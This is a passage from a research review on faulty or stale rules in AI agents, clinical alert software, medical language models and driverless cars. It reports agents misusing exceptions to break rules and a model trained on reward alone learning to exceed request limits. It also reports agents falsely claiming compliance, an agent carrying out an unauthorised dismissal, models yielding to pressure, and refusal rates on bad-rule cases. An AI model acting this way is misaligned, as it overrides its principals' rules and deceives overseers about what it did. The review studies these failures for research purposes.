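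The figure of 57.5% is probably too high, because it comes from another model, GPT-5.4, which tended to give too much credit when judging whether a response had examined the rule. Two human reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether a response helped the user, with chance-adjusted agreement of 0.89 and 0.93, but agreement on whether it had examined the rule was only 0.59 and 0.51. GPT-5.4's negative verdicts were more reliable, and the reviewers confirmed 96% of them.

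The refusal rate includes responses that offered sympathy or suggested legal remedies, which may be reasonable advice. More than half of the cases called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but even in the others, models failed to help 59.6% of the time. Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of cases with a bad rule, the highest rate of any model, but also in 33.5% of the control cases, so a willingness to break rules doesn't necessarily show good judgement about them. Pattison and colleagues regard refusal in the bad-rule cases as a failure of moral reasoning. But a model has only the user's account and can't check it, and someone who wanted to evade a sound rule could describe it as unjust.

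An agent can hold on to a mistaken belief in much the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed agent runs. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. The errors were wrong beliefs and actions rather than wrong rules, and the sample would not include agents that corrected themselves in time.

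### Working around a rule

The agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied usually recovered from stale instructions. In 130 of the 133 runs where they used an outdated path, they went on to reach the current one, typically within two more steps and mostly by searching the project. An outdated path is easy to recover from because the failed command or missing folder shows that something is wrong, whereas an agent that gives a patient a bad referral gets no error message.

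Most other research on rule-breaking agents uses sound rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement for consent. This research shows how readily agents evade rules that obstruct their tasks, but not whether they would do so more often if the rules were wrong.

Training can create this tendency. In Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a small model completed jobs with the help of an outside service and had permission to make only a certain number of requests to it. The instructions stated the limit, and the model could finish every task within it, but it could do more work by exceeding it. Each figure comes from 48 attempts:

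| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with a penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Used extra requests when allowed | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

When the reward counted only work, the model learned to break the limit, much as models trained on rubrics learn to pad their answers. An engineer would have seen real progress, because the model did do extra work. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks had a tempting limit, the model ended up breaking the limit for more reward in 97.9% of attempts. With the penalty, it broke the limit in only 8.3% of attempts, and it still usually made extra requests when it had permission.

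The penalty relied on an automatic check that detected every violation. If the limit had been too low, the same training would presumably have taught the model to obey it just as reliably. The model trained on work alone would have ignored that limit, but only because it ignored correct limits as well.

The penalty also helped when rules changed in the middle of a task. On 32 new tasks in which an earlier check or approval stopped being valid, the model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone. But the agent could learn of these changes as it worked, whereas an agent with a stale rule typically has no sign that anything has changed.

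Agents also misuse exceptions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 openly available models in 97 office scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's request. In some runs, the software also told the agent to keep going until it had finished, and prompted it again if it stopped. The table gives the average share of runs in which agents broke the rule:

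| Source of the rule | Not told to keep going | Told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

When agents broke a rule, it was rarely because they had missed it. Among agents told to keep going, 98.3% of violations of document rules occurred after the rule had appeared in front of the agent. Lee and colleagues had a model examine a sample of 178 violations, all from tasks on which the same agent had kept the rule when nobody told it to keep going. The most common method, found in 52 of them, was to use an exception whose conditions the agent did not meet. In one scenario, a payment had only one of the two signatures it needed. The procedure included an alternative route for re-sending a payment that the bank had returned. Gemma 4 12B wrote down this condition and then used the route anyway. This is a cruder form of the policy misuse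 that Li and colleagues observed, since the agent didn't need to reinterpret the rule.

Adding an exception for emergencies is the obvious way to fix a rule that fails in a cardiac arrest, but an agent under pressure to finish may then treat an ordinary case as an emergency.

The gap between the two rows of the table also supports Xu and Wu's explanation. The rules differed only in their source, yet agents broke the ones in documents far more often. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents followed a stale rule because it arrived as an instruction. In the office scenarios, they often broke sound rules because those rules arrived as tool output, which ranks below the user's request. Whether an agent follows an expert's rule may therefore depend more on where a developer puts it than on whether it is right. Results also varied widely between models. When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the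 document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

Wording and social pressure also affect whether agents comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend suppliers under a regulation that favoured environmentally certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when told that the regulation required certified suppliers. When also told that violations carried a small fine and that the company was unlikely to be caught, it complied only 34% of the time, apparently because it treated the fine as a cost to weigh rather than the rule as a prohibition. An expert could therefore weaken a rule just by adding accurate information about how regulators enforce it.

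An urgent deadline had the largest effect. Compliance fell to 9% or less in all 12 models when the user claimed to be in a hurry and the prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned the small fine. The agents were mostly open about what they were doing, and they mentioned the regulation in 96.0% of violations.

Similar problems arise in healthcare administration. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care, for example by ordering a walking frame and finding out which insurer would pay. Across 14 models, agents achieved everything the patient needed in 921 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of these (28%). In 164 runs they acted without a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share medical records. Scores based only on successful outcomes would not have revealed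 any of these violations.

### Stopping and reporting

An agent that works around a faulty rule without telling anyone leaves it in place for the next agent. In the 133 runs where Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents used an outdated path, they mentioned the mismatch in 21 final reports. They never suggested correcting the instruction file, and no agent edited it in any of the 732 runs, though the users had asked only for a bug fix. Human developers had also overlooked the same stale lines through 2, 13 and 4 later edits of their files.

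Whether an agent reported the fault seemed to depend on when the agent found it. When the bug report named the faulty function, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually ran into the outdated test command while checking its own repair, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vaguer, it ran into the command earlier, while trying to reproduce the bug, and it mentioned the problem in none of 20 runs.

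Agents report conflicts when someone asks them to. Codex CLI named the conflict in 2 of 80 runs without Xu and Wu's extra sentence and in all 80 with it. This improvement takes only one added sentence, but it works only if the agent can see the conflict. An agent reading a bad medical rule may see nothing that contradicts it.

Stopping is harder than reporting because it leaves the task unfinished. In the office scenarios, agents could follow the rule only by stopping, since everyone who could have approved an exception was away. Agents often did stop, but telling them to finish the task made them less likely to. Many developers include such an instruction, which may weaken an important safeguard against faulty rules.

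The agents disclosed 67 of the 178 violations that Lee and colleagues sampled. In 60 others, they falsely claimed to have followed the rule, and in most of the rest they described what they had done without saying that it broke a rule. The models that broke the most rules also tended to disclose the smallest share of their violations.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with longer rule sets. Each of its 65 tasks comes with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, adapted from one of ten written by experts in fields such as insurance and medical billing. As of July 2026, the best model met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. Several tasks require the agent to stop and refer the matter to a particular person. In one, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who is neither of them orders one. GPT-5.5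 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

In nearly every failed attempt, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. A company that relied on its agents' reports to find faulty rules would therefore miss many of them, and might be unable to tell whether a bad outcome came from a rule or from an agent that had ignored the rule.

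### Whether to follow a rule that seems mistaken

When an agent has good reason to think a rule is wrong, the argument for disobeying it is that doing so can prevent harm. If a model recognises that a user's father is in cardiac arrest but first tells the user to see a doctor, the father could die, which whoever wrote the rule would not want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalise this argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, showing that when people sometimes give orders that don't match their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows orders literally.

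This advantage shrinks if the robot misunderstands what people care about or how reliable their orders are. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should judge when to obey, but err on the side of obedience. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, but that machines are sometimes wrong too, and people should then be able to reject their refusals.

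Even an agent that recognises most wrong rules can be mistaken in most of its objections. Suppose an agent works with 1,000 rules, 2% of which are wrong, as in the earlier example. The agent recognises 90% of the wrong rules but also mistakes 5% of the sound ones for wrong. It will then object to 18 of the 20 wrong rules and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only 27% of its objections will be justified. If it disobeyed every rule it objected to, it would break 49 sound rules to avoid following 18 wrong ones, which would be worthwhile only if following a wrong rule did, on average, more than about 2.7 times as much harm as breaking a sound one. If the agent mistook only 1% of sound rules for wrong, about 65% of its objections would be justified, and the case for disobedience would be much stronger.

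Predictability is another reason to obey. Explicit rules lose their advantage of being easy to audit if an agent departs from them whenever it sees fit. Hospital staff might also have arranged their work around a rule that makes little sense to the agent, and so depend on the agent to follow it.

People can also manipulate the agent's judgement. The calculation assumes that the agent misjudges sound rules by chance, but a dishonest user can cause these mistakes deliberately. If an agent breaks rules in emergencies, dishonest users will invent many emergencies, and the effect of deadlines on the purchasing agents suggests that these claims needn't be very convincing. Ranking instructions above tool output limits this danger, which is why developers accept that agents will sometimes obey stale files.

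Reporting a rule is a middle course between obeying it and breaking it. In the example, the agent would send 67 reports, and someone would have to read them all to find the 18 bad rules, but the agent would not break any sound rules. After reporting a rule, the agent could still follow it, or pause if following it might cause serious harm. Pausing also leaves less room for manipulation than disobeying, because a false story would delay the task but would not get the agent to break the rule.

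Reporting a wrong rule works only if someone reads the report in time. For a stale coding convention, a note at the end of the task is enough. But someone whose parent has collapsed can't wait for a reviewer, and pausing would do the same harm as following the bad rule, so the rule's author has to decide in advance when the agent may depart from it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes disobeying a user from disobeying the developer. An agent that overrides a user's order with the developer's authorisation disobeys the user but still acts as the developer intended.

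An agent must also be able to use such permission well. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models a human leader and an agent that may override the leader's orders, cites research suggesting that an agent needs to understand and be able to follow an order before it can override it selectively. Many of the office agents fell short of this, using exceptions even though they had just read the conditions and did not meet them. Where possible, a developer can have ordinary software check the condition instead, for example by confirming that the bank returned a payment before letting the agent use the alternative route. Software can't check a user's description of a cardiac arrest in this way, so the developer has to compare the harm of giving emergency advice to someone who doesn't need it with the harm of withholding it from someone who does.

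## Cases from clinical guidelines and hospital alert rules

Hospitals have used software to apply medical rules for decades, so they have a longer record of rule failures than AI developers do. This software, called clinical decision support, checks a patient's record against expert-written rules and alerts the doctor when a rule applies. It can fail by showing an alert when it shouldn't or by missing one it should show. Most of this software applies its rules directly and isn't trained on them, so its faults show how rules fail and how long the failures last, but not how a trained model would respond to faulty rules.

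### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often makes the thyroid gland underactive, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted patients taking it to have a thyroid test every year. Its programmers created an alert for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent test. The alert identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the alert.

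Existing patients kept the old code in their records, so their doctors still saw the alert. Even without the fault, new patients wouldn't have triggered it until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. Afterwards the number of alerts fell only gradually. In February 2013 a researcher tried to demonstrate the alert on some test patients and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed it the next day.

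Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe this fault and three others at the same hospital, all in ordinary software. After the amiodarone discovery, they plotted the daily count for each of the 201 active alerts and found a long gap in one graph. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, but the reminder for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without filling in any values, and the software treated the blank conditions as never met. The hospital's change log recorded neither the edit nor its reversal, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to trace them. They suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

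| Alert | Cause of the fault | Duration | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests with amiodarone | New drug code | Over 3 years | 9,774 missed alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 850 days | 176,708 missed alerts | Graph of past alerts |
| Many reminders at once | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 wrong alerts | Users' reports |
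| Drugs to prevent blood clots | Failure of an outside drug database | 19 days | 69,592 wrong alerts | Users' reports |

The number of patients affected is smaller than the number of alerts, because the same alert can appear many times for one patient. Even so, doctors are clearly more likely to report unwanted alerts than missing ones. They complained at once when the upgrade filled a healthy two-month-old boy's record with reminders to order mammograms and smear tests, but when an alert fails to appear, they see nothing to complain about.

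Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computing. All but two had experienced such faults, and 11 reported four or more a year. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list, so the survey can't establish how common faults are across hospitals.

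*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classifies 68 faults from 14 American sites, a larger collection that helps separate bad rules from bad programming. In 11 cases the clinical design was wrong, for example because an expert specified only one type of the blood thinner heparin when the alert should have covered them all. Another 14 were mistakes in building a sound design, such as typing 10 instead of 16 for a minimum age. Ten arose because nobody updated the rule when a new code or term appeared, and another ten came from defects in the record system. Most of the rest involved outside services, moving rules between computers, or changes in how the system recorded data.

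By this count, about one fault in six began with the expert. But the researchers could count only faults that somebody had noticed, and a medical mistake in a rule is harder to notice than a broken alert. Users reported 37 of the 68 faults. Of all 68, 33 caused wrong alerts and 18 caused missed alerts, but missed alerts probably make up a larger share of the faults that nobody has found.

### A condition the authors left out

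Some of these faults recur across hospitals because rule writers make the same omission. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, again in ordinary software, where a rule mishandled the route by which a patient takes a drug. In eight of them, the rule ignored the route when it mattered.

One hospital's alert reminded doctors to offer treatment to smokers who weren't already receiving any. The rule checked patients' medications for a list of ingredients that included varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet to help people stop smoking. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The drug database automatically added the spray to the list, so the rule counted smokers who used it for dry eyes as already treated, and the reminder stopped appearing for them. One of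 the researchers found the error after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

At several other hospitals, a reminder to give beta-blockers to heart patients failed to appear for those who used timolol, a beta-blocker in eye drops for glaucoma. An alert for cyclosporine had the opposite fault. Transplant patients who swallow the drug need blood tests, but the alert also appeared for people using cyclosporine eye drops. Users who dismissed it typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected it. Such comments exposed three of the nine faults, and all three were alerts that appeared when they should not have.

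Making every rule depend on how the drug is given would not be safe either. One hospital turned off its duplicate-drug alert whenever two prescriptions had different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and tablet, but it also silenced the alert for patients receiving one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding.

A change in hospital policy can have the same effect as a new product. At the Mayo Clinic, an alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. In April 2023, staff began dismissing the alert without acting on it much more often. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Clinical staff explained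 in interviews that the clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert had also been created for infection-control administrators, and bedside nurses, many of them new, considered it outside their job. The researchers recommended showing it only to the administrators. Because several problems coincided, the increase can't be attributed to the masking change alone.

### What overridden alerts would teach a model

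Doctors override most alerts. In South Korea's large teaching hospitals, they override 73% of those from the national drug-checking system, and studies in other countries report rates of 62% to 95% (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*). In a three-year study of drug allergy alerts, doctors overrode 81.1% of about 158,000 alerts (cited in Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*).

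A developer could train a model on millions of overrides, treating each as an expert's label, but an override can mean that the rule is wrong, that the alert duplicates an earlier one, that the doctor knows something the record omits, or that the doctor has stopped reading alerts. The reason is often missing. In two Saudi hospitals, staff overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that the share of overrides judged to be justified ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

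Doctors' overrides of alerts make poor training labels even when most of the overrides are right. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 alerts concern a dangerous prescription. Doctors act on 60 of these and on 40 of the 900 alerts about safe prescriptions. They override the other 900 alerts, and 860 of those overrides, or 96%, are right. But a model trained to label every overridden prescription as safe would learn the wrong label for 40 of the 100 dangerous ones.

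Doctors don't override alerts at random. If they always dismiss a particular interaction alert because it is usually trivial, the model will learn never to give that warning, even for the few patients who need it. Random mistakes would mainly slow the model's learning, since the labels mark 96% of safe prescriptions as safe but only 40% of dangerous ones as safe, a $J$ of 0.56. Missed alerts cause a different problem because they leave no label at all. The records from the amiodarone years include patients who went without a thyroid test, with no sign that anyone should have ordered one.

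Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe another way for overrides to mislead a model. In their example, a system correctly recommends starting a heart failure drug, and 35 of 50 primary care doctors refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they have never started anyone on the drug. The usual way of learning from preferences assumes

$$P(\text{override}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R_{\text{referral}} - R_{\text{drug}}]\big)$$

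where $R$ is the value of each choice, $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the better one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With $\beta$ set to 1, an override rate of 70% implies that the referral is better by about 0.85. The model would therefore stop recommending the drug, and the researchers call this suppression bias.

Their remedy is to estimate each doctor's skill along with the value of each treatment, and to give skilled doctors a higher $\beta$. This can't be enough by itself, because in the formula even a doctor with no ability to judge overrides a correct recommendation only half the time. Lack of skill therefore can't produce a 70% override rate. The system must also identify overrides that come from lack of skill and exclude them from the estimate of $R$, which the proposal provides for. But if the recommendation were wrong,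 a system that tends to attribute overrides to lack of skill could discard the ones that would have corrected it. The researchers work for a company that has tried to learn from overrides in practice, but they haven't yet published results.

Jeong and colleagues avoided override labels in their system for blood thinners, which combines expert rules with a trained model. The model learned from 75,200 prescriptions to predict when a pharmacist would step in. Pharmacists had marked only 1.1% of these as errors in routine work. When at least two pharmacists reviewed every prescription on two later days at the same hospital, they marked 2.6% as errors. The routine labels may have missed errors, although the later figure is based on only 12 cases.

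The expert rules in the system came from drug labels and databases. In a pilot, 12.6% of 667 alerts were technically incorrect, partly because the software retrieved old laboratory results or miscalculated how long treatment had lasted. The team revised nine rules and added six. All 88 alerts in the next test at that hospital were technically correct. The trained model can add warnings that the rules lack, but it still can't override a wrong rule, because the system assigns a risk of 1 to any prescription that breaks a rule, whatever the model predicts.

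### The race adjustment in kidney equations

The best-known case of a withdrawn medical rule reappearing in trained models concerns the kidneys. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. In the research that produced the standard American equations, Black participants had faster measured filtration on average than other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level. The authors added a multiplier for Black patients, first in 1999 and again in a revised equation in 2009, and commonly explained it by a difference in muscle mass. For a man with raised creatinine, the 2009 version is

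$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159\ \text{(if Black)}$$

where eGFR is the estimated filtration rate. Laboratories built the equation into the ordinary software that reports test results. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, it gives 18 if he isn't Black and 21 if he is. American patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier alone could delay a Black man's place in the queue.

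The software applied this rule as intended, so no malfunction exposed it. Doctors and medical students objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and some hospitals dropped the multiplier on their own. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race, which gives 19 for both men. From 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to restore waiting time that Black patients had lost.

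Whether the old rule was wrong depends partly on its purpose. The multiplier reflected an average difference in the study data. Inker and colleagues (2021) found that the replacement they developed slightly underestimates filtration in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others. The task force accepted some loss of accuracy to avoid using race to estimate kidney function.

A laboratory can replace an equation quickly, but decades of textbooks, articles and web pages still contain the old one, and language models learn from them. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. All four gave race-based answers to some of them. Asked how to calculate kidney function, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included race and justified it with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. The models apparently learned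 the race multiplier and its discredited explanation from text written before the correction. Nobody had trained them to apply it as a rule. The four chatbots date from 2023, so their answers are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, learned directly from a small group of experts. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York devised hypothetical patients and specified how they would treat them, and IBM trained the system on these cases. Ross and Swetlitz (2018), reporting for the medical news site STAT from internal IBM documents, found that the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two specialists supplied the recommendations for each cancer.

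The documents describe "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test and that no real patient received the advice. Internal reviews at IBM and complaints from doctors who used the system revealed the faults, but the public learned of them only when the documents leaked.

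Invented cases are limited as training data because they include only the complications their authors thought of, much as the robot designer's map contained no lava. The public record doesn't show that this caused the bleeding error, since the system could also have learned badly from sound cases.

Agreement with other doctors was an unreliable check on the system. A hospital in Bengaluru compared the system with its own cancer specialists on 638 breast cancer cases and found 93% agreement, while a Danish hospital abandoned it after its doctors agreed with it only about a third of the time. The Danish result might reflect errors, or treatment habits in New York that don't suit Denmark. Medical rules vary between countries. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* introduces 30 cases in which American advice on brain and spine imaging conflicts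 with another country's.

### Models given revised or conflicting guidelines

Guidelines now reach medical AI by several of the same routes as the kidney equation and the New York specialists' preferences. According to Kaul and Khurshid, many medical language models have guidelines in their training data, and some systems search only guidelines when they draw up a treatment plan. A model can therefore retain an old recommendation from training even when its search retrieves the new one.

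*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o often followed guidelines published after its release. An inspection of 20 such cases showed that this happened because new editions repeat much of the old advice, and some recommendations require only general medical knowledge or ordinary courtesy. A model can therefore score well on a new guideline while being wrong about everything that changed in it, which makes it easy to underestimate how often models follow outdated advice.

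*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, a small study of hepatitis B, avoided this problem by testing only the changes. The researchers wrote five cases in which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines lead to different treatments, and they questioned GPT-4 within days of the 2024 guideline's release. Seven physicians judged its answers 51% consistent with the new guideline when it answered without the guideline's text, and 91% when it had the text.

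Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, ran a far larger test on newer models. They collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines, gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new edition, and asked for an up-to-date recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it applied the change in full. Results for five of the models show the range:

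| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The best model gave a clinically incorrect answer in about one case in twelve, even though it had the new evidence. Larger models did better overall, but within a model family the gap between recognising a change and fully applying it barely narrowed with size.

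This resembles the behaviour of the coding agents that pointed out a conflict and followed the stale file anyway, but the cause seems different. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and 4.5% mixed old and new advice. More often, the model left out a condition, covered the wrong group of patients or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Suppose a new guideline restricts a drug to patients with normal kidney function. An answer that recommended the drug without mentioning the restriction would be dangerous even though it was based on the new guideline.

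When a new recommendation replaced an old one, Qwen3-4B recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but applied it fully in 41.1%. Outdated content remained most often when only the strength of the advice had changed (10.7%) and least often when the advice was entirely new (3.0%). Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness to 82.6%, but barely changed how often it applied updates fully.

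The last column of the table overstates the danger, because an incomplete answer isn't necessarily wrong. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. GPT-5 extracted the guideline changes, verified them and graded the answers, so a misreading at the first step could have gone uncorrected. The clinicians mostly agreed with its grades but were somewhat stricter about completeness. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models didn't have to find the new guideline or realise that one existed.

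*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may defend an outdated cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. Such a defence can be very convincing, because a doctor who checked the cited trials would find that they were real.

Conflict can also come from the institution that deploys the model. *Cannot, Should Not, Did Anyway* describes 221 clinical scenarios in which a model should decline, either because essential information is missing or because the request breaks professional or ethical rules. Under neutral instructions, ten leading models almost always recognised that they should decline. When the instructions applied heavy institutional pressure, most of them complied with requests they had previously refused, and some first named the rule they were breaking. Adherence to ethical and professional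 limits fell about 20 percentage points more than recognition of missing information. A hospital's mistaken but forceful instruction could presumably override a sound medical rule in the same way.

### Compared with having no rule

A list of failures makes medical rules look worse than they are, because case reports rarely cover alerts that worked. The useful comparison is between a system with an imperfect rule and the same system without it. While it was broken, the amiodarone alert at Brigham and Women's still appeared 23,519 times, about 71% of the expected number. Deleting the rule would have removed those reminders too.

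Most research finds that such systems help on average. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) cites evidence that they reduce medication errors and lead doctors to order more of the recommended treatments, tests and vaccinations. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 studies of medical rule software and reports improvements such as a 30% reduction in harm from drugs, but only four of the studies were randomised trials and nearly half were descriptive. Overriding alerts also seems to do less harm than one would expect from how often it happens. Légat and colleagues found only one study that measured harm from overridden allergy alerts, and such harm was infrequent.

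Some similar evidence exists for trained models. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, language models scored between 4.25 and 4.72 for agreement with guidelines, and clinicians scored 2.86. The models also scored higher for avoiding harm. These were ratings of written answers, so they don't show that patients would have done better. Agreement with the guidelines may also have influenced the safety ratings.

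A faulty rule can still be worse than none if people rely on it. Prictor describes a Korean hospital that introduced software to block excessive doses of its most dangerous drugs. Excessive orders became rarer, but nine got through before the hospital found and fixed a programming error. A doctor or pharmacist could reasonably have taken the absence of a warning as confirmation that the dose was safe, and so skipped a check they might have made by hand without the software. Prictor concludes that clinicians are still expected under Australian law to catch the software's mistakes, which is hardest when the mistake is a missed alert.

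## Cases from driverless cars and aircraft

Most hospital alert software applies its rules directly, but a driverless car mixes written rules with trained models. Typically, a perception system identifies what is around the car, a prediction system estimates what other road users will do, and a planner chooses the car's path. Any of these can contain rules, learned components or both, and companies rarely publish which. The best public evidence comes from crash investigations and recall filings, although manufacturers write the recall filings themselves.

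### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), rates the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

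Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software could therefore classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified a car as blocking a priority vehicle when the car should have stayed still.

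A design rule was therefore at least partly at fault. Keeping out of a bus's way makes sense when the bus is trying to move, but not when it has stopped to let children cross the road. The fix supports this reading, since the new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. But the immediate trigger was the new prediction method, and Waymo doesn't say whether that method was learned. As with the amiodarone alert, a change elsewhere in the software exposed a weakness in a rule that nobody had edited.

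Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Austin's school district had by then documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

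On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo also supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

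"Most" is hard to interpret without the numbers, which NHTSA has kept confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished installing the fix, and almost a year has passed since. Suppose, with invented counts, that there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 36 school weeks. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about 69%. Waymo's figure is also incomplete evidence, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

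The later incidents may also have other causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but even a correct rule about school buses would have failed here, because the worker had given the car a wrong answer about whether the rule applied.

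### Closed lanes, floods and hand signals

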